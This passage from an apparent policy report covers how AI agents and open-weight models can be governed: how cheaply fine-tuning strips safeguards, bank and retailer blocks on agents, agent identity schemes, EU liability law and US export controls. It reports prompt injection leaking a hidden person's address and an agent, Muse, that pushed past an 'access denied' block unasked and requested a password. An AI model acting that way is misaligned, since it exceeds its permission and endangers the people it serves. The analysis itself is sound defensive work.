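These methods can only make modification more expensive. As Casper and colleagues put it, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. What matters is whether the cost is high compared with what an attacker can spend. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* required:

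6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 12 billion billion calculations

The attack would take about nine hours on one H100 card running at 40% of its top speed. At the spot price mentioned earlier, roughly $2 an hour per card, that would cost less than $20. If suppression during training raised the cost twentyfold, it would still be under $400. The attack did not restore all the missing knowledge, and an attacker would also have to find suitable text and understand the results, which may be much harder than paying for the computing. Even so, a safeguard that counts as durable by current standards would not delay a well-funded group for long. It would do more to stop people who only want to download a working model, at least until someone else shares a modified version.

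*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a graduated approach to open-weight release, calls such safeguards promising but at an early stage. O'Brien is more worried. He thinks developers of open-weight models have barely begun to use filtering, the simplest method, and have neglected the research needed for stronger methods.

### Why one developer's restraint may only buy time

All these methods depend on a developer's willingness to use them, and other developers may not be willing. A capability becomes public on the earliest date on which any capable developer releases it. If developers 1 to *n* would release it on dates *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the public gets it on:

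*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, can each build an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill. A would publish in March 2027, B in June and C in December.

| Who holds back | When the skill becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | March 2027 | None |
| B, C or both | March 2027 | None |
| A alone | June 2027 | 3 months |
| A and B | December 2027 | 9 months |
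| All three | When a fourth developer publishes | Unknown |

If only A withholds its model, the public gets the skill three months later. If B withholds too, the delay grows by another six months, but B withholding alone has no effect. B can therefore truthfully say that withholding would make no difference while A intends to publish, and A can say that withholding would gain only three months. If both publish on these grounds, the public gets the skill nine months earlier than if they had cooperated.

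The problem gets worse with more developers. If each of three developers independently has a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. With ten developers it is 65%, even though each is as cautious as before.

Tencent's and Moonshot's changes have the same limit. Ding and Anderson don't mention any similar step by DeepSeek, whose models are popular with hackers. If DeepSeek publishes a model with the skills that the other two companies removed, attackers will be able to use it. The changes would then have protected the public only until DeepSeek's release, and would have left Tencent's and Moonshot's customers with weaker tools for legitimate security work.

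Supporters of wide access make a similar argument about laws in a single country. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models wouldn't reduce the threat from hackers, because people everywhere else could still get the models. In the example, a rule about who may use a model changes none of the three dates. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if the United States penalises open-weight models, other countries will take the lead in them. If A were American and B and C were not, a rule that stopped only A would gain three months, and B and C would no longer have to compete with A.

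Three months could help if defenders used them to repair software, but would help much less against a threat that takes years to prepare for. A has far more influence than the table first suggests, because nothing B and C do has any effect until A agrees to hold back. Anyone who wants to delay a dangerous capability should therefore start with the developer likely to publish it first, which by late 2026 was probably a Chinese company.

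## Hosts, registries, banks and websites that can still refuse service

Even when nobody can recall a model, an agent that runs on it usually depends on other businesses. Some supply the model's files and often the computing power, and others run the banks or websites where the agent acts. Each of these intermediaries can refuse to serve it.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | Whom it may wrongly block | Where its reach ends |
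|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or code hub | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Storage and downloads | Researchers and professional security testers | Copies on other sites and machines |
| Skill registry | Submitted skills and their authors | A listing | Authors of security tools that resemble malware | Installed skills and pages they link to |
| App store | The app and the permissions it requests | A listing and updates | Small developers | Programs from elsewhere and services on the web |
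| Host of open-weight models | Requests and answers | A request or a whole account | Defenders who ask about attacks | Private machines and rival hosts |
| Cloud company | Who pays, what they rent and where traffic goes | The machine | Customers whose machine someone else has hijacked | Hardware at home or with another company |
| Bank or card issuer | Logins, recipients and amounts | A login or a payment | Customers who can't easily use the bank's own app | Other banks, and harm that involves no payment |
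| Website | Visits to its own pages | A page, an account or an order | People whose browsing looks automated | Every other site |

### Sites that distribute models, skills and apps

A hub can remove a model's page and suspend the account that uploaded it. It can also search for identical copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Companies also use hashes to protect themselves. Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare that DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks model files this way. But changing just one of a model's billions of weights gives the file a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies. To recognise an altered model, a hub would have to compare the models' weights or answers, which is much more work.

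Since removal doesn't reach existing copies, it mostly stops people who wouldn't search very hard, which may still be most people.

Broad rules would also affect legitimate users. A hub that banned every model without safeguards would hinder researchers trying to build stronger safeguards. A code host that removed attack tools would take them from the professionals whom companies pay to test their defences.

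Skill registries have an easier job in one respect, because a few accounts can publish most of the malicious skills, as on ClawHub. Making new authors wait for a review would slow these accounts down, but would also delay honest authors. A registry can't remove a skill from a user's computer unless the harness checks for withdrawn skills, and users can switch off that check in their own copy of the harness.

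App stores have more influence over Muse than over OpenClaw. Removing Muse from the stores would make it harder for new users to find, although they could still reach it on the web or in WhatsApp. OpenClaw does not need an app store, so stores can do little to stop people from using it. Operating system makers have more control than app stores because they can limit what any program on the device can read.

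### Companies that run open-weight models or rent out machines

Much of the demand for open-weight models goes through companies that could refuse to serve it. On OpenRouter, which sells access to Kimi K3 and many other models, 60% of token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes the figure from a congressional report on American companies' dependence on these models.

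The figure covers only one service and leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it may overstate the share of open-weight models in American AI use. It also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model privately, which is why the congressional report warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The figure also counts tokens rather than people, and one agent that works all day may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking a chatbot occasional questions. It therefore shows that a host could stop a large amount of open-weight use, but not what proportion.

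The largest models need so much hardware that people are likely to keep using hosts to run them, but a customer whom one host turns away can try another. A marketplace like OpenRouter could cut someone off from many hosts at once, although the customer could still go to a host directly. Hosts could also share lists of banned customers, which would make bans more effective but make a mistaken ban much worse for the person affected.

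A company that only rents out machines can see who is paying, how many chips they use and where their traffic goes. But the customer's model runs inside the rented machine, and the company doesn't normally read the text it processes. It often learns of abuse only when a victim complains. It can then shut the machine down, but this also stops any legitimate work running on it.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints". Machines with dozens of data-centre chips are a plausible chokepoint for a model the size of K3, at least until a home computer can run an equally capable model.

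### How banks locked agents out

Within weeks of Muse's launch, several large American banks and brokers blocked it from their customers' accounts. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab announced similar positions three days later, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Morgan Stanley also began blocking agents.

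Wells Fargo puts the risk of using agents on its customers. Under *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, starting on 24 November. The bank also reserves the right to block particular agents.

Most of these banks still let agents read some information. At JPMorgan, an agent can get a customer's balance through an approved connector such as Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, but it can't send money or pay a bill. Read-only access prevents unwanted transfers, but a hijacked agent can still pass on what it has read.

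The banks have a good security argument against shared passwords. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, with no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. If money goes missing, the bank may be unable to tell whether the customer, the agent or a thief sent it. Mistakes can also be permanent. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that there is "no undo button on a wire transfer".

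There is little evidence so far that agents have caused losses. Banks have found agents inside customers' accounts, and some reportedly tried to do more than the customers had asked. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reporting by Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed case of a customer losing money this way. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems.

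It is also hard to tell how well the blocks work. Schwab's chief executive said the firm stops 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move money, though PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports dozens. Schwab can count only the attempts it notices. The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* describes what happened when a journalist told Muse to open an account at OCBC Bank in Singapore, which said it had blocked the agent. Muse first got an "access denied" page, at which point a person would probably have given up. It kept trying without being told to, reached the login page and asked her for her password.

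Agents can also spend a customer's money by card. JPMorgan blocks purchases when a customer has given an agent the card number, but agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, the payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a virtual card that works only once, so a thief who steals the number afterwards can't use it. Merchants complain that these count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept.

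### How Amazon and Target limited Muse

On 20 September, people who sent Meta's Muse assistant to Amazon's website began seeing a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it about the agent, that Muse didn't identify itself and that it appeared to store customers' passwords.

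Meta says it keeps the passwords where the model can't read them. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found no independent check of this claim and no published evidence for Amazon's suspicion. It also notes that Amazon hasn't explained how it detected Muse, which uses an ordinary browser and appears to websites as the user's own activity. Smaller shops may find such agents hard to detect, since only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic, according to a survey in PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

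Target set a narrower limit. Its site restricts automated clicks at checkout, so a woman who tested Muse there had to enter her details herself, Panamericana reported. The agent could still search, but a person had to act before any payment was made. For most shoppers this seems better than a complete block, although it wouldn't help someone who wants an agent to reorder groceries overnight.

Amazon has few other ways to keep agents out. A site can name unwanted automated visitors in its robots.txt file, but they can ignore it, and Meta has published no name for Muse for Amazon to list. American anti-hacking law has also become less useful to websites. On 4 August a federal appeals court found that when Perplexity's shopping agent visits Amazon for a customer, the customer is the one gaining access, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under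 CFAA* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

The ruling may not protect Muse. Perplexity's agent runs on the customer's computer, but Muse runs on machines Meta provides, and the court did not decide what happens when the company controls the agent. In the meantime, Amazon can enforce its conditions of use against its shoppers.

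### Whether the blocks protect customers or incumbents

They probably protect both. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from current accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. Someone with $10,000 in such an account would gain $320 to $490 a year. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

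The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts customers' spending and moves their money to earn more interest. JPMorgan evidently thinks the risk of letting software move customers' money is sometimes acceptable. It can test and supervise Smart Cash in a way it can't with outside agents, but it also decides which accounts Smart Cash offers.

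Amazon has similar interests. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, partly by showing sponsored products to people browsing its pages, and agents don't browse the way people do. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, identifies itself to other shops and lets them opt out, so Amazon is at least asking Meta to do something that Amazon does too.

The fear of a sudden flight of deposits may be exaggerated. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and customers' inertia make a bank run unlikely soon. If so, banks have a weaker commercial reason to keep agents out, but customers are also missing out on less than Slok's figures suggest.

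A better test of the banks' motives is whether they will admit a rival's agent that meets strict security standards. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections but has given no date. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. In a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the investor David Sacks said American Express is already an authorised connection in Muse, which lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some smaller banks are giving agents access too. If their customers suffer few losses, the big banks will find it harder to justify a complete block.

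Banks are justified in refusing shared passwords, even if doing so is also profitable. Who controls the approved way to access accounts is a harder question. A 2024 American rule would have made banks share account data for free with services their customers authorised. A court stopped its enforcement, and the regulator is now reconsidering whether banks may charge. JPMorgan had already moved to charge companies like Plaid, so safer account access for agents could also become a source of income for banks.

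### How an agent could identify itself

Agents could sign in under their own names, with permission from the people they work for. In October, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra published a draft standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined as design partners.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three things such a system needs. Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a legal person. Certification gives some assurance about how the agent behaves. An agent ID holds this information in a form that others can check.

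Suppose a customer wants an agent to pay an electricity bill from a bank account and do nothing else. Combining Poppy with some related proposals, the process could work like this:

1. The agent gets a credential. In the design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the bank sends the agent's software a random number, and secure hardware on the agent's machine creates a pair of keys for that bank alone. The private key never needs to leave the hardware. The bank keeps the public key, along with proof that the hardware is genuine.
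2. The customer signs in on the bank's own page and links the agent's key to the account. The link specifies what the agent can do and when its permission ends.
3. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the bank checks each signature with the public key. Web Bot Auth, a similar system for ordinary web requests, checks signatures against registered keys, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026).
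4. If the agent tries something sensitive, such as paying a new recipient, the bank sends the details to the customer's phone and waits for approval. The request doesn't pass through the agent, so a hijacked agent can't change what the customer sees.
5. The customer or the bank can cancel the key at any time. The customer keeps the same password, and other agents keep working.

In this example the bank issues permission and the hardware maker vouches for the key. Other designs divide the work differently. Descope, which sells sign-in software, has a Poppy-based product that identifies an agent from a published document about it, so the agent doesn't have to register with each site first (Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026)). A visit under Poppy can also begin without a sign-in, and that may be enough for asking about stock or a returns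 policy, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. The partners hope to add payments later.

It is less obvious what a credential should cover for an agent than for a person, because an agent may behave differently after its owner changes its model or adds a payment tool, yet keep the same key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording the model, tools, memory and approval limits along with the owner's name, and asking for new approval when a tool is added. It lists changes to the model or prompt, tampering with memory and detected injections as reasons to revoke a credential. The bank would learn of most of these only if the agent's software reported them, and the owner of a copied harness can alter that software.

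Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. *Agent Authenticator* limits the damage by using short-lived access tokens. If a token lasts ten minutes and a website misses the cancellation, the agent can keep using it for at most ten minutes. In the registry scheme of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a website can check an agent against stored records without contacting the registry each time, and the agent's home system sends out cancellations. If the connection fails, the stored records may be out of date.

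A website can use a valid signature to identify whose permission to withdraw, but the signature doesn't show that the agent is behaving well. An agent that has followed an instruction hidden in an email still has its key, and Matt Robb's Muse would have passed every identity check while it gave out his address. *Proof-of-Agentness* adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved either.

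Anyone who hosts their own agent can create a pair of keys at home, but signatures made with them show only that the same keyholder has returned. Strangers can rely on those keys only if someone trustworthy has connected them to a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this to lending to a company, where the bank checks the state's register to find out whether the company exists and who runs it. No equivalent public register exists for agents.

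### What happens when an agent stays anonymous

An agent's operator can choose not to identify it. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Identification therefore works only where websites refuse unidentified agents, which they can do only if they can tell those agents from people.

Blocking unidentified agents without also blocking people is hard, even with a good detector. Suppose an online shop has a million visits, 10,000 of them by unidentified agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It will block 9,500 agents and 9,900 people, so more than half of the visitors it turns away will be human. The shop could ask flagged visitors to prove they are human, but this makes extra work for people who browse in an unusual way, perhaps because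 of a disability.

Developers who identify their agents honestly may also be worse off than those who don't. In September, Amazon used its robots.txt file to tell 99 named agents to stay off the entire site, but Muse, which had no published name, wasn't on the list. If naming an agent mainly gets it refused, developers will stop doing it. Identified agents need some benefit that anonymous ones don't get, such as access to a checkout or higher limits.

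Identifying agents' owners reduces their privacy. If every agent carried its owner's name, a website could connect what the owner read, asked and bought, and someone looking for help with an abusive partner might reasonably avoid using an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that an identity can be linked to an agent without being published. An issuer could keep the name and reveal it only after a serious complaint. Using a separate key for each website, as *Agent Authenticator* does, also makes it harder for sites to combine their records. But the issuer would still know who owns each agent, and a government could demand its list or a thief could steal it.

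It makes sense for services to require more identification where an agent can do more harm. Reading a public page should require none. Posting under a pseudonym might require a credential from an issuer that can suspend the agent without naming its owner, which would have given Scott Shambaugh somebody to contact about the post attacking him. Moving money already requires an identified account holder, so identifying the agent as well reduces anonymity very little.

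### Requiring evidence for the action instead

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a different kind of control for consequential actions and compares it to how society controls doctors. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

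For software, the agent would hold no power to release a program itself. It would proceed as follows:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service, the hub, gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources. One system confirms that the program passed its tests, another that two people approved the code, and a third that a scan found no serious flaws. Each statement carries the request's number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another release.
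3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that outsiders can check for tampering.

The agent can't forge the evidence, because it doesn't have the other parties' keys. This holds for a hosted model and for a downloaded one whose owner has removed every safeguard.

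The method also avoids much of the trouble with anonymous agents, because a bank that demands the same evidence for every large transfer doesn't have to work out whether a person or an agent is asking. But people then have to go through checks designed for agents, and more checks mean more failures. If a request needs answers from three outside services, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, about 3% of legitimate requests will fail. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this burden would be out of proportion for routine actions.

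The evidence shows only that the stated conditions hold. A source can sign something false, or a fact can change before the statement expires. The agent may also have misunderstood what its user wanted. Or someone may have split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rule, as with the series of bank transfers earlier.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration and illustrates it with examples, but this falls short of a trial with real customers. The approach suits actions that an institution already controls, such as a bank transfer or a prescription. It offers much less protection against a cruel blog post or a fraudulent message, because an agent can publish or send those without asking anyone for evidence.

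## Law and liability for users, developers and distributors

A person harmed by an AI agent may seek compensation. A company that sells a hosted agent is easy to find and can usually pay. If a private person runs a copied agent on a downloaded model, that person may be the only one the victim can sue, and may have little money. Governments can order companies to restrict a model, but such orders don't delete private copies.

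### A leaked address

Suppose Anna's agent reads her email and has standing permission to answer it. One message contains the new address of her friend Ben, who moved to get away from a violent former partner. The former partner writes to Anna, posing as a courier with a parcel for Ben. The agent finds the address and sends it to him. He goes there and injures Ben, whose lost wages and treatment costs come to €100,000.

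Ben's strongest claim is against the attacker, but the attacker may be in prison or have no money. Ben never used the agent, so he probably has no contract with anyone who supplied it, but he could sue Anna or a company for negligence. In most legal systems he would have to prove, roughly, that they should have taken care to protect people like him, that they didn't, and that this caused his injury. They would answer that the attacker caused it. That defence is weaker if they could have foreseen such a crime.

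Whether Anna was careless depends on what she knew and did. If she kept the default settings of a product advertised as needing no technical experience, a court may find that she behaved as most people would. She would have more trouble defending herself if she had turned off OpenClaw's approval prompts and knew that Ben was hiding.

Ben could also try data protection law, because his address is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for distress as well as lost money. But it exempts purely personal or household activities, so it is more useful against a company than against Anna. The company may argue that Anna decided what the agent did with her email.

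### Product liability in the European Union

Under a new Product Liability Directive, Ben can bring a claim without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

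The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Directive covers software however people receive it, including as a cloud service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is generally defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Ben would argue that an agent should never send a third person's home address to an unknown sender. The company would argue that a human assistant could have fallen for the same trick. Neither argument is obviously right, and courts have had little chance to decide what people are entitled to expect from an agent.

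Only the company has the logs, but once Ben has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The company also can't reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited a flaw in its product, which would matter if the hacker had used prompt injection.

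Liability also depends on the kind of damage. Ben can claim for his injuries, and for psychological harm if it is medically recognised. The leak alone would not support a claim, because the Directive's recitals exclude claims based only on a breach of privacy or a financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Anna would have no claim under the Directive if her agent had sent her savings to a fraudster, but she might have one if it had destroyed her family photos, since the loss of private data counts as damage.

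OpenAI extended dots to Europe on 2 December, a week before the new rules took effect. The 1985 rules still apply to products marketed before the cut-off, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software at all. But companies change hosted agents constantly, and the new Directive treats a product as newly marketed if an update substantially modifies it, so courts will have to decide which updates meet that test.

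#### Free software

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers OpenClaw's volunteers and its non-profit foundation. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in OpenClaw as well as in the parts it adds.

It is less clear how courts would treat a company like Moonshot, which gives away Kimi K3's weights but also sells access to the model. Ben could argue that the free download advertises the paid service and is therefore commercial. Moonshot could argue that the weights alone are not a finished product, or that whoever altered them caused the defect. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland, but whoever uploads an altered model may be anonymous.

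#### Differences between countries

A directive normally doesn't bind private companies until each country has written it into national law. In October, Germany had made considerable progress and Spain was at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft law five days before it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain has only a proposal, and its Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to report late that year.

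The Directive does not cover claims that depend on fault, such as Ben's claim against Anna. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. After the agent incidents of 2026, some members of the European Parliament wanted new legislation. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagreed about whether to bring the rules back. One Green member responded to worries about innovation by saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house.

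Under Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, Italy already gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the victim can also claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer. In Italy, such a claim could help Ben a great deal, but only if Anna has insurance that covers what her agent does.

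### Who is left to sue

The table assumes that the new Directive applies and that a private individual, Anna, runs the agent.

| Possible defendant | Company's hosted product | Copied harness, hosted model | Copied harness, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | If she was careless | If she was careless | If she was careless; often the only defendant within reach |
| Harness maker | The company, without proof of fault | Probably nobody, if the software is free and non-commercial | Probably nobody, for the same reason |
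| Model developer | The company itself or its supplier | The provider, if Ben can show that the model was defective | Doubtful if the weights were free, and hard to pursue abroad |
| Host | The company itself | Usually the model's provider | Nobody if the agent runs at home; possibly a business that sells access to the model |

With a hosted product, Ben doesn't have to work out whether the model or the harness failed, because one company is responsible for the whole product. If that company bought the model from another company, the two can argue later about which of them pays.

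If Anna used a copied harness with a hosted model, Ben could sue a solvent company, but his case would be harder. The model's provider can argue that its model only produced text, and that the harness sent the email because Anna had set it to act without asking her. The evidence about permissions is on Anna's computer, and the provider has only its own record of the conversation. Ben would have to show that the model itself was unsafe, for example because it followed obvious instructions from strangers.

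If the agent ran on a downloaded model, Anna may be the only person he can claim against. If she has €15,000 in savings, no insurance and no other assets, he can recover at most 15% of his loss, before legal costs. He would recover nothing if he couldn't identify her, as Scott Shambaugh couldn't identify the operator of MJ Rathbun. A company that rents out the machine may know who is paying, but it supplied only the computer and would usually have had no reason to know about the email.

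The Directive partly addresses this problem. If nobody is liable or those who are liable can't pay, a country may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but it doesn't have to create one. A small levy on paid agents could fund such a scheme, but then people who use a company's product would pay for harm done by people who don't.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

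The AI Act imposes duties on companies but doesn't entitle Ben to compensation. A breach could still help him claim it under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents are AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or its maker intends it for one of eight fields, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that answers email is in neither group, but one that screens job applicants is high-risk. A small firm that adapted OpenClaw to screen applicants could become its legal provider, with all the duties that involves. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for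 high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Anna has no duties under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company behind a hosted agent has to design it so that people who deal with it directly know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This rule would have helped the man who came to buy Matt Robb's keyboard if the sale had been in Europe, but the attacker in Ben's case would have ignored it.

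#### Exemptions for open models

As adopted in 2024, the Act has two open-source exemptions. The exemption for AI systems, which would cover a free harness, doesn't apply to high-risk systems, prohibited uses or the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The exemption for general-purpose models frees developers from writing some technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

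A developer loses the model exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, a model like Kimi K3 would pass that limit after:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

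Developers now commonly train large models on that much text or more, so K3 is probably over the limit. It may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Act requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and distribute the model, and Moonshot demands a separate agreement from some larger companies that sell access to K3.

#### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

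These powers are strong against a company that sells a hosted model in Europe but weaker against a foreign developer of an open-weight model with little business there, because the Commission may struggle to collect a fine.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly for assuming that an AI system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a defined role. Agents often don't fit these assumptions. In 2025 Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine, and a later version did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The test in one place was a poor guide to how the agent would behave among other people. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can also change its model and tools at any time.

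### China's rules on agents and exports

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers because of concerns about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. At about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around the software.

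These policies are compatible because the state, like any employer, can decide what runs on its own computers while encouraging other people to use the software. The restriction is fairly easy to enforce, because the organisations own the machines and can inspect them. It does little to protect households that install the same program.

China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a broader measure in October. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face restrictions on use abroad. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, thinks China is trying to balance commercial expansion with strategic control.

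If China adopts such a rule, it could delay the public release of dangerous capabilities more than an American rule would, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The government would have to enforce it before publication, even for models that appear only on Chinese websites. Depending on the final text, the rule could also leave people in China free to misuse the same tools.

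### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The US government order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to control goods and technology leaving the country. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, notes that the department has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an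 Export?* points out that the letter also didn't identify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the case depends on what counts as a "release". A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. The department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

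The department could reply that foreign developers can distil a model by asking it enough questions, so access eventually gives them the technology. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because, under the rules, giving a foreigner an ordinary finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can work out much of the code from the program.

The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every foreigner from every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

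Members of Congress seem to have doubted that existing law was enough. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. It would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes another bill, the ENFORCE Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for exports of AI systems that may threaten national security.

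The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A week later the government lifted the controls. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the dispute ended through private letters, with no published standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy the government next time. It also warns that companies may become less open about flaws in their models if disclosing them can lead to a shutdown.

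Export law fits model weights much better than it fits access to a hosted model, because the weights are the technology itself. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government's legal position is probably strongest before a developer publishes the weights and very weak afterwards. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also argues that controls on weights would be hard to enforce, because officials track physical goods by things like serial numbers and a copied file has no equivalent.

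### American measures against Chinese models

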